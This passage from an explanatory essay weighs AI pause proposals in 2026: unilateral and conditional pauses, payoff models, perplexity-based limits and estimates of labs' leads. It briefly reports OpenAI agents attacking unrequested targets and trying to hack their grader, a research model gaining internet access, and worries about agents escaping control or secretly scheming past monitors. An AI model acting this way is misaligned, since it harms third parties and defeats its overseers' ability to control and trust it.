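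The plan ends with a release just before the careless companies catch up, or "at the last possible moment", in Alexander's words as Vitalik quotes them. Waiting gives a company more time for alignment, but if it waits a day too long, it leaves the outcome to its rival. The rival's progress therefore sets the deadline, whether or not the system is safe by then. Timing the release is hard because the company needs accurate information about the rival's unreleased models. If it isn't sure, it has a strong reason to release early.

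Vitalik's summary stops at the release, so it doesn't explain what the aligned AI would do about a careless company that is still a few weeks behind. Doing nothing would leave the danger from that company in place, while stopping it by force would mean that a private developer had used overwhelming power against a competitor. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be dangerous even if alignment succeeded. A tiny group, possibly one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and some of the options those systems offered would amount to taking over the world.

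A more detailed version of Plan C might resolve these problems. In *Plan A*, written the day after the scenario came out, Larsen (2026) complained that nobody had publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth. He thinks a plan that has never been worked through concretely is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions. Larsen co-wrote the scenario, so he has an interest in the comparison, but Plan C's four-step outline does leave a lot out.

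### When would stopping be better?

A small calculation shows what must be true for Alexander to be right. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody in the debate has endorsed them.

- *p* is the chance of a global pause if nobody stops unilaterally.
- *a* is the chance of a good outcome if there is a global pause.
- *c* is the chance of a good outcome under the fallback.
- *d* is how much a unilateral stop raises *p*.
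- *h* is how much a unilateral stop lowers *c*.

Without a unilateral stop, the overall chance of a good outcome is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. With one, it is (*p* + *d*)*a* + (1 − *p* − *d*)(*c* − *h*). Subtracting the first from the second shows that stopping is better when

*d*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p* − *d*)*h*

The left side is the benefit of making a global pause more likely. The right side is the damage to the fallback, which matters only if people have to rely on it.

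| | Fallback fairly promising | Fallback nearly hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *a* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *c* | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| *d* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *h* | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Benefit of stopping, *d*(*a* − *c*) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Damage to the fallback, (1 − *p* − *d*)*h* | 0.0425 | 0.017 |
| Good outcome without stopping | 54% | 18% |
| Good outcome with stopping | 51.75% | 20.3% |

Alexander is right in the first case and his critics are right in the second, by a little over two percentage points each time. Pessimism about alignment alone doesn't quite reverse the answer. If *c* falls to 0.10 and *h* stays at 0.05, the two sides are 0.04 and 0.0425, and the fallback is still narrowly better. But *h* would probably fall too, since there is less to lose when a plan rarely works.

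The parties disagree least about *a*, though Alexander doesn't treat a global pause as safe. He worries that a pause could last so long that the deal collapses, as arms control treaties have. He notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years and New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. He also thinks a country hiding 1.5 per cent of the chips might be able to build a decisive military AI after a decade or more.

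The value of *p* matters because the fallback is less important if a global pause is likely. With the other numbers from the first case, stopping is the better choice if *p* is above 0.55, and Alexander's estimate is presumably lower. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post, calls a pause or slowdown in AI research "relatively likely" because researchers and decision-makers are increasingly worried. But it expresses uncertainty about what China would do, and a pause without China wouldn't be global.

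People disagree much more about *c*. Someone who thinks alignment under Plan C is almost hopeless would put it near zero, while Decker, who sees no realistic path to extinction for at least three years, would presumably put it far higher. People don't even agree on the signs of *d* and *h*. Alexander thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely, which would make *d* negative. Stopping would then be the worse choice whenever it does any harm to a fallback that is worse than a pause. Mowshowitz expects reasonable calls to stop to help both plans, which would make *h* negative. Stopping would then be the better choice even if it helps Plan A only slightly. Coxon's resignation doesn't settle either sign, because nobody has shown that it made a global pause more likely or a careful company's lead smaller.

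The result also depends on who resigns. One employee's resignation has a tiny effect on both plans, so the decision depends on the ratio between the effects. With the first column's values for *p*, *a* and *c*, resigning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a pause by at least 2.25 times as much as it lowers the fallback's chance of success. With the second column's values, the threshold is 1.125 times. A famous researcher whose work mostly advances capabilities could easily meet both thresholds, but an obscure alignment researcher might meet neither.

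All of this assumes only two outcomes, a global pause or no pause. Mowshowitz objects in his reply that there are more. For instance, a weak agreement that delayed superintelligence by a year wouldn't be a global pause in Alexander's sense, but it could give a company following Plan C far more time than its own lead would.

### Decker's economic argument

Decker, whose post Mechanize sponsored, supports Alexander's conclusion on economic grounds, arguing that a company needs a lead and some market power to afford safety. A company with few close competitors can absorb the delay of spending an extra month monitoring each new model, while one in a fiercely competitive market could lose customers to quicker rivals.

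Market power lets a company spend more on safety, but it doesn't give the company a reason to. Decker partly concedes this when he says the spending will probably be "ideologically motivated". His argument therefore supports a lead only for a company committed to using it for safety, even when its shareholders would prefer profits. A less committed company could just as easily use the same lead to earn more.

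Decker also thinks a pause now would come too early. He argues that an AI that killed everyone today wouldn't survive, because there are far too few robots to maintain what it depends on, so a self-interested AI wouldn't try. He doesn't expect capabilities to explode suddenly either, because each new generation of models has taken exponentially more computing power to create. In his view, a hostile AI would have to hide its plan from other AIs for a long time. He compares a pause to OpenAI's 2019 decision not to release its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. He thinks that decision looks rather silly in hindsight, and he expects a pause on today's models to look the same once much better ones arrive.

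Some people expect less time. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence is probably only a few years away. Even if Decker is right about three years, that is a short time for the US and China to negotiate. *AI 2040*, which assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, still doesn't have them reach a deal until 2029. A company that wants to be three months ahead in 2029 also has to keep racing until then, and its progress may help its rivals advance.

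Decker's next objection is that companies may treat warnings of danger as a ploy, because they hear the same demand to stop from people who oppose AI for many reasons, including bad ones such as resentment of successful people or a dislike of change. An army might likewise suspect a ceasefire offer from an enemy caught at a disadvantage. He thinks companies would be more willing to listen if they could still expect future profits and if the warnings carried real information. In his view, treating work at an AI company as indecent wastes the chance to persuade them.

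This warning is reasonable for a political movement, but it applies less to insiders such as Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, because AI companies can hardly dismiss their own researchers as people who dislike technology.

Decker's last argument is that nobody will ever know that they have solved alignment. Developers can't prove that a model isn't secretly scheming, and if they use other AIs to check it, they can't prove that those aren't scheming too. A pause that lasts until there is proof would never end, so he thinks calls for a pause are calls for a permanent stop. He illustrates the lack of proof with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which visitors to an unfamiliar island hear people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean only female rabbits or describe the animal's speed, and the visitors can always find another translation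 that fits. People still manage to communicate, and Decker thinks we'll likewise have to accept alignment that is solved well enough, without proof.

But a visitor who misunderstands "gavagai" can find out tomorrow and correct the mistake, while people may not get a second chance with a superintelligence whose goals are slightly wrong. His argument is also a problem for Plan C. If nobody can tell whether alignment has worked, a company that has spent its four months on safety will release its system without knowing how much safer it is than the rival's. A global pause at least lets researchers gather evidence until they judge it good enough, even if they never have proof.

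### Anthropic's reasons for working at the frontier

Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic also thinks that some of the most serious alignment problems may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to those models. The field's history gives this some support. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked mostly on theory and toy experiments. Some of that work turned out to have little relevance to modern AI.

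Research access is a stronger reason to have a very capable model than to keep building better ones. A company could stop training new models and study the ones it has, as Irving proposes. However, those models might not show the problems that matter most, and they would become increasingly outdated if other companies kept training new ones. But a company doesn't need a three-month lead to study a frontier model. It could do the same research while level with its rivals, or perhaps slightly behind them.

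The premise that powerful AI is coming anyway is harder to assess. Any single company can truthfully say that the others would continue without it, but the companies can't say this collectively. The claim is also weaker for a leader that others copy than for a company in fifth place.

Amodei claims that careful work reduces the risk, a view that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the operational excellence theory of alignment. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the theory is true, and alignment mostly requires careful testing, good security and the discipline to delay a release, a well-run company in the lead is very valuable. If alignment instead requires an idea that nobody has had yet, being well run helps much less, and a few months' lead may not be long enough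 to find one.

CA23 opposes Anthropic's strategy but lists several other arguments in its favour. One is that lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few fully laid-out plans for achieving it. Another is that the strategy might be optimal if the risk of misalignment is negligible. CA23 also suggests that people today are not very moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to accumulate power, but this seems an odd argument because people today run Anthropic too. The argument from negligible risk is more serious, but it is awkward for Anthropic, which justifies its focus on safety by saying that the risk is large.

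### Influence on rivals and on the law

A company at the frontier may also affect how its competitors behave. CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of their safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. The argument is plausible because customers and regulators can point to the leading company's safeguards and ask why another company lacks them, and competitors cannot easily claim that a precaution is unaffordable when the most successful company already takes it.

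The quick replies to Amodei in September seem to fit this pattern. But support for slowing down predated his essay, so his rivals may have been ready to agree with whoever spoke first. Parekh also notes that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, and says the American and Chinese governments passed.

In his second essay, Amodei tries to use commercial success to win legislation. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. He also proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Politicians have more reason to take these proposals seriously from a company that would have to obey them than from an outside expert.

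Samin alleges in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Anthropic has instead used its influence to lobby against regulation, including a requirement for AI companies to have responsible scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company must have before it builds more capable models. According to Samin, Anthropic also mostly failed to support SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. Samin also says that the company's representatives talk about alignment in public but tell officials little more about the risk of extinction than OpenAI's lobbyists do. These are a critic's allegations, and the lobbying over SB 1047 took place two years before Amodei's essays on pacing. If the allegations are accurate, Anthropic's success gave it influence but did not ensure that it would use that influence to support stricter laws.

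The proposed speed limit may be a better test of the claim that having a safety-minded developer in the lead improves the law. It would bind the fastest company first, so Anthropic could lose some of its lead by supporting it. But if the limit slowed every company equally, Anthropic would stay in front.

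## Proposals for conditional and shared pauses

Geoffrey Irving's proposal needs only one company to begin, whereas a speed limit on every company needs a law or an agreement, which could take years. Irving imagines a frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announcing that it has stopped capability research. The pause might cover only its frontier training runs, the huge runs that produce its most capable models, or it might also cover small capability experiments. The researchers move to alignment and products, so the company keeps selling and improving what it already has. It asks other companies and governments to help adapt and strengthen the terms. If nobody else pauses, it starts training again.

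The company writes its own definition of the pause, which Irving thinks makes the pause much easier to carry out. A chief executive can tell particular teams to stop and let the rest continue. Five companies negotiating a pause would have to agree on what counts as a capability experiment, though they organise their research differently and each would want wording that suited it. In Irving's version, that negotiation comes later, and the company that paused first gradually adjusts its terms to what others can do.

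*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues that people who call for unilateral stops have no plan for a race that continues without them. The plan to resume answers much of this complaint.

### Why promising can be harder than pausing

Irving does not think a promise to pause if rivals do is easier to ask of a company than an ordinary pause, even though the company gives up nothing until its rivals stop. An ordinary pause only requires the company to instruct its own staff. To keep a conditional promise, it has to decide what would count as a rival stopping, watch for it, and act on what it sees. Suppose a rival announces that its next training run will start six weeks late but keeps its researchers working on better algorithms. Somebody would have to persuade the board that this was a pause, or that it would become one if the company responded. Irving doubts that companies often act on evidence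 this ambiguous.

Irving's plan doesn't fully avoid the problem, since the company must eventually judge whether enough others have joined. But if the evidence is unclear, a company that has paused stays paused by default, while one that has only promised to pause keeps racing. The paused company's investors and staff may be tired of waiting, however, and could use unclear evidence as an excuse to resume.

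Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes a similar sequence on a larger scale in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the pause is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

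### Two companies and a deadline

Suppose two frontier developers, Alder and Birch, choose each month whether to pause or race. The payoffs below are invented and count safety as well as profit. Each cell gives Alder's payoff for the month, then Birch's.

**Both companies are wary of winning alone**

| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alder races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

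**Both companies are confident about winning alone**

| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Alder races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Wary and confident companies differ only in the value they place on racing while a rival pauses. A wary company values it at 3, because it would pull ahead but might lose control of what it built. A confident company values it at 5, because it expects to keep control and take the market.

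A wary company prefers to pause if the other pauses (worth 4, against 3 for racing) and to race if the other races (worth 2, against 0 for pausing). If Alder thinks Birch will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so Alder should pause only if *q* is above two thirds. Two wary companies could therefore race indefinitely because neither trusts the other to pause. A confident company prefers to race whatever the other does, even though two confident companies would both do better if both paused. Game theorists call the wary case a stag hunt and the confident case a prisoner's dilemma.

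Now suppose both are racing until Alder stops on 1 January and announces that it will resume on 1 March unless Birch has stopped by then. If Birch does stop, both stay paused for the rest of the year. The totals for the year, again with Alder first, are:

| | Wary companies | Confident companies |
|---|---|---|
| Both race all year | 24, 24 | 24, 24 |
| Birch stops at once | 48, 48 | 48, 48 |
| Birch stops on 1 March | 40, 46 | 40, 50 |
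| Birch never stops and Alder resumes | 20, 26 | 20, 30 |
| Birch never stops and Alder never resumes | 0, 36 | 0, 60 |

Alder loses 4 points if it pauses for two months and the pause fails, but 24 if it stops indefinitely and nobody joins. If Birch is wary, it should stop at once as long as it believes that Alder really has. The deadline matters much more if Birch is confident. Birch then gets 60 points by racing all year if Alder never resumes, but only 30 if Alder resumes in March. If Alder is going to resume in March, Birch does best by racing until the last day of February and then stopping, which gets it 50.

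Alder can therefore learn something about what Birch wants from how quickly it responds. The trial is worth running if Alder thinks the chance of a wary Birch stopping at once is above one in seven, or the chance of a confident Birch stopping at the deadline is above one in five. If Birch never stops, Alder learns that Birch either doubts the threat to resume or cares more about winning than assumed here.

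In the real race, Alder may be two months behind when it resumes, and its later payoffs may be lower than 2. A confident Birch also has a reason to announce a pause and keep training in secret, because that earns it 5 a month instead of 4. If both companies can tell when the race is about to end, for example with the first superintelligence, each will be tempted to break the agreement just before then. A threat to resume is strongest early in the race, because once superintelligence is a month away, Alder may have no time left to punish a company that cheats.

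### From an option to pause to a plan for pacing

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic made something close to a conditional promise to slow down. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company's essay "When AI builds itself" documented how much of its research its own models were now doing, and said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic indicated that it would slow down only as part of a worldwide effort. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported its reason, which was that less cautious developers would carry on.

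In March, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, had argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development needs capability restraint, the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. But worldwide coordination is a very demanding condition for using it, and a company that will slow down only after everyone else agrees is unlikely to start the agreement.

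Amodei's September essay went further because Anthropic would take the first step alone. He cited AI's recent acceleration and the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

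In the first of the plan's three steps, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

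The evaluators are the most useful part of this for a shared pause. They would make it much harder for a company like Birch to announce that it had stopped and then carry on in secret, and they could spare its rivals some of the guesswork that Irving thinks companies handle badly. Anthropic committed to the step immediately, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported a few days later that OpenAI had too.

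Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to show the problems that matter now. In his view, studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do show those problems, and he believes spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

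### The objections from Meta and Nvidia

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a coordinated slowdown, though they meant slightly different things by it. Altman said progress would still be rapid, just slower than it could be. Musk wanted competitors to spend a week or two testing each other's new models, since they understand the technology and have an incentive to find faults. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers and probably funded by the industry.

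Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected the idea. As Huamani reports, he argued that each company already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely, faces significant liability if they cause harm, and can slow down on its own whenever it needs to. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that market forces were enough and no new laws or regulations were needed. He thinks each company should pace itself until it is confident it has something the market would appreciate.

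If they are right, there is no prisoner's dilemma, because a company that races recklessly will mainly hurt itself. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, since patients can sue and customers can leave. It is much less plausible for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company, because a company can't lose more than everything it has, however many people it harms. Huang also runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers train on, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

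Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but said that a handful of companies must not control the process. Karpf made a similar objection to letting Anthropic set the pace. An agreement among a few leading companies could make the world safer and also keep out competitors, which is one reason antitrust law makes such an agreement difficult.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure the stopping point

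A shared pause needs a way to tell when it should begin. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing models by how well they predict text after pretraining, which developers already track (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If it assigns the correct token probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Lower values of either mean better prediction.

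The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) traces the loss of OpenAI's models on internal code that the company keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, which means its uncertainty was roughly that of a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

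Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

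There may not be much time to agree on a pause. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for METR and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

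A limit of this kind would reduce Irving's ambiguity problem, since companies could compare numbers instead of guessing at each other's intentions, but the numbers aren't yet comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. The second company could then appear to have crossed a limit that its equally capable rival hasn't reached. OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy.

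Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Each company measures it on its own code, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures show almost the same loss, about 0.904, for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, but Anthropic's capability index scores them at 127 and 142.5 because OpenAI improved o1 more after pretraining. If companies capped only pretraining, Kaplan expects they would work harder on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

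Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while their models stayed under the limit. Whoever resumed first could then make a sudden jump. Stein-Perlman and Lifland both prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. That seems better if the aim is to save time. Loss may still be useful as one of several warning signs, as Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows.

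### The November essays

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because he thinks people can build it safely. But he says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

His speed limit on self-improving AI could be a waiting period. After developing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. Customers could still use the model in the meantime. Lifland likes the idea and estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a very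 uncertain model, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. But according to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier or government overseer. That is a serious gap if rivals are supposed to give up progress based on OpenAI's promises.

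### China and the limits of an American pause

A US-only agreement might allow a shorter slowdown than Amodei wants. He estimates that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the year or two of slowdown he hoped for in September could use up the whole lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that China would therefore have to take part.

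In a footnote, Amodei applauds the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and for encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could help both countries respond to an escaped swarm of agents, and officials who use it may learn to trust each other. But governments would choose what to report over it, so it wouldn't reveal a secret training run. Neither government has agreed to train more slowly. Amodei also wants the US to keep its export controls on chips during any talks. The controls may preserve some of the American lead, but they also give China a reason to suspect that a slowdown is another way of keeping it behind.

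People often confuse this kind of shared pause with a unilateral one. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a dialogue in which a supporter keeps explaining that America and China would both slow the training of new models while existing chatbots kept running. The opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses. The supporter would rather discuss the real difficulty, that China might refuse to sign or sign and cheat.

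### The pauses that have happened

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some of their own training since August.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model |
| Length | Two weeks | Under two weeks | At least six weeks |
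| Reason | Probably the summer's security incidents | A research model gained limited internet access | Better security and alignment before training |
| Did rivals stop too? | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it by early December |

OpenAI announced the August pause on the 18th, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the dates of the September pause and the reason for it. Altman and Brockman later wrote that it had a "real competitive cost", though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

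Amodei announced the third pause in his November essay, and the many reports of it include ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

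Lifland's model suggests that it matters much less. Because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, he estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this less dramatic measure to have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research.

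*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have expected safer models to sell better, or agreed with Lifland that the delay would change very little. A company may lose less from a short pause than the 2 points a month that Alder loses, at least while it keeps selling its products.

All three pauses support Irving's view that a company can fairly easily stop on its own terms. OpenAI's September pause also fits his claim about evidence, because it followed a concrete event inside the company rather than a theory about what rivals would do. But the three pauses are weak evidence of whether rivals would join a conditional pause, because neither company is known to have invited others to stop by a given date. Anthropic's competitors learned of its delay only after it had begun. OpenAI had good reason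 to fix its containment whether or not anyone followed, and its rivals had no reason to think their response would affect when it resumed.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team, thinks the company's view of its rivals makes cooperation harder than it needs to be. He left about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), in late November, and updated it on 1 December. In it, he argues that people who sincerely believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to compromise on safety. They also have a reason to keep thinking badly of the competitors, because their own acceleration is harder to justify if the competitors turn out to be decent.

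He believes this has made Anthropic dogmatic and hawkish about both its American rivals and China, and has held back national and international cooperation. Such pessimism could do a lot of damage, as the example of the wary companies shows. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI would both prefer a shared pause, they will race if each thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to pause.

Zarkesh also praises Anthropic for bringing in evaluators, delaying its training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety, which is close to what Irving asks for. He admits that OpenAI may favour a limit based on perplexity because it would suit OpenAI. But he considers the publication of its loss figures a sincere gesture of goodwill, since the company gave up closely guarded information with no assurance that anyone else would do the same.

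*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) cites Business Insider as reporting that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. In his November essay, however, Amodei disputes that Anthropic's "race to the top" has ever meant building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He says it means showing that responsible practices work, so that rivals copy them to attract staff and customers, and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to do this.

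Kaplan's post is better evidence than either man's account of Anthropic's motives, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic published its loss curve twelve days after OpenAI published its own, so one company's unilateral step did lead its main rival to reciprocate. But Kaplan also explained why the measure would make a poor limit by itself. His objection about reinforcement learning looks right, whatever Anthropic's motives. Zarkesh had warned that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate them from its competitive interests. He suggests that Amodei and Altman talk to each other directly instead of through essays and posts.

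## How large a lead might be and how it would be used

If Amodei and Altman can't agree on a pause, Plan C has to work with whatever lead a careful company has when its AI becomes dangerous. People can only estimate that lead from indirect evidence.

### Why leads are hard to measure

The simplest way to measure a lead is to compare release dates. If one company releases a model in March and a rival releases an equally good one in June, the first company seems to be three months ahead. But companies choose when to release, and a careful one that spends months testing a finished model will look slower than it is. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a 24 November Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most capable internal models can be safely released, and that some were debating whether to train new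 ones at all. If either company keeps its best model to itself, outsiders can learn very little from release dates about who is ahead.

Benchmark scores avoid this problem when companies publish them for unreleased models, but the apparent lead depends on which benchmarks are used. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one number. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates on this index put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview roughly on the existing trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably includes more internal benchmarks, the company seemed to have made about half a year's progress in two months, an apparent lead of four months that the outside estimates don't show.

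METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In February 2026, METR's estimate was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. At the current rate of progress, that would put Anthropic a little over three months ahead. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 70 and 47 minutes, a lead of about two months. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on both measures, even though OpenAI had released it two months earlier.

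The error bars are also wider than most of the leads people argue about. After METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference equal to more than four months of progress at today's rate. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

### What a month's lead is worth

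In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the leader is *m* months ahead and both companies improve at this rate, its models' time horizon is 2 to the power *m*/3.6 times that of its rival's models.

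| Lead | Leader's horizon divided by rival's | Rival's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 22 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

A one-month lead is therefore barely noticeable. Someone who used the 27-hour and 22-hour models side by side might not be able to tell which was better. With a twelve-month lead, the leading developer's model can do several days' work, while its rival's can do a morning's.

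These are ratios of task length, though, and a model with 1.8 times the time horizon isn't 1.8 times as dangerous. A small difference could matter a great deal if it separated a model that can escape its developer's control from one that can't.

How much time a capability gap represents also depends on the pace of progress. At today's rate, a rival with a 15-hour model needs three months to reach 27 hours. It would have needed almost six months at the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, and it would need only six weeks if it improved twice as fast as now. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post about METR's January update, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't slowed by November 2026. A company that relies on today's capability gap may have a much shorter lead than it expects when it wants to pause.

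### CA23's estimate and the gaps between companies

CA23's forecast of a lead of less than a month applies to the moment when Anthropic would want to use it. The forecast is part of CA23's own reconstruction of Anthropic's "revealed strategy", a phrase adapted from economics, where researchers infer what people want from what they do. Anthropic has not published or endorsed that plan.

Amodei's account of the "race to the top" needs less of a lead. In an October reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the approach works far better when the company practising it is at the frontier. A company level with its rivals is at the frontier, so it could set an example without being ahead, though it would have no lead to use under Plan C.

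CA23 grants Anthropic six points before criticising it. Five are the arguments about influence on policy, rivals' safety practices, human morality, negligible misalignment and the scarcity of worked-out plans. The sixth is that Anthropic's models are "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's". Prosaic misalignment means ordinary misbehaviour that people can already see, such as cheating on a task or ignoring an instruction. If CA23 is right, Anthropic has an advantage that doesn't depend on time. But this advantage helps Plan C only if good behaviour in today's models carries over to much more capable ones, which is one of the main points of disagreement in this debate.

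CA23 still considers the strategy deeply flawed, and the first objection is that Anthropic would have so little lead to spend.

The available estimates of the gaps differ in date and method, so they can't simply be added together.

| Gap | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
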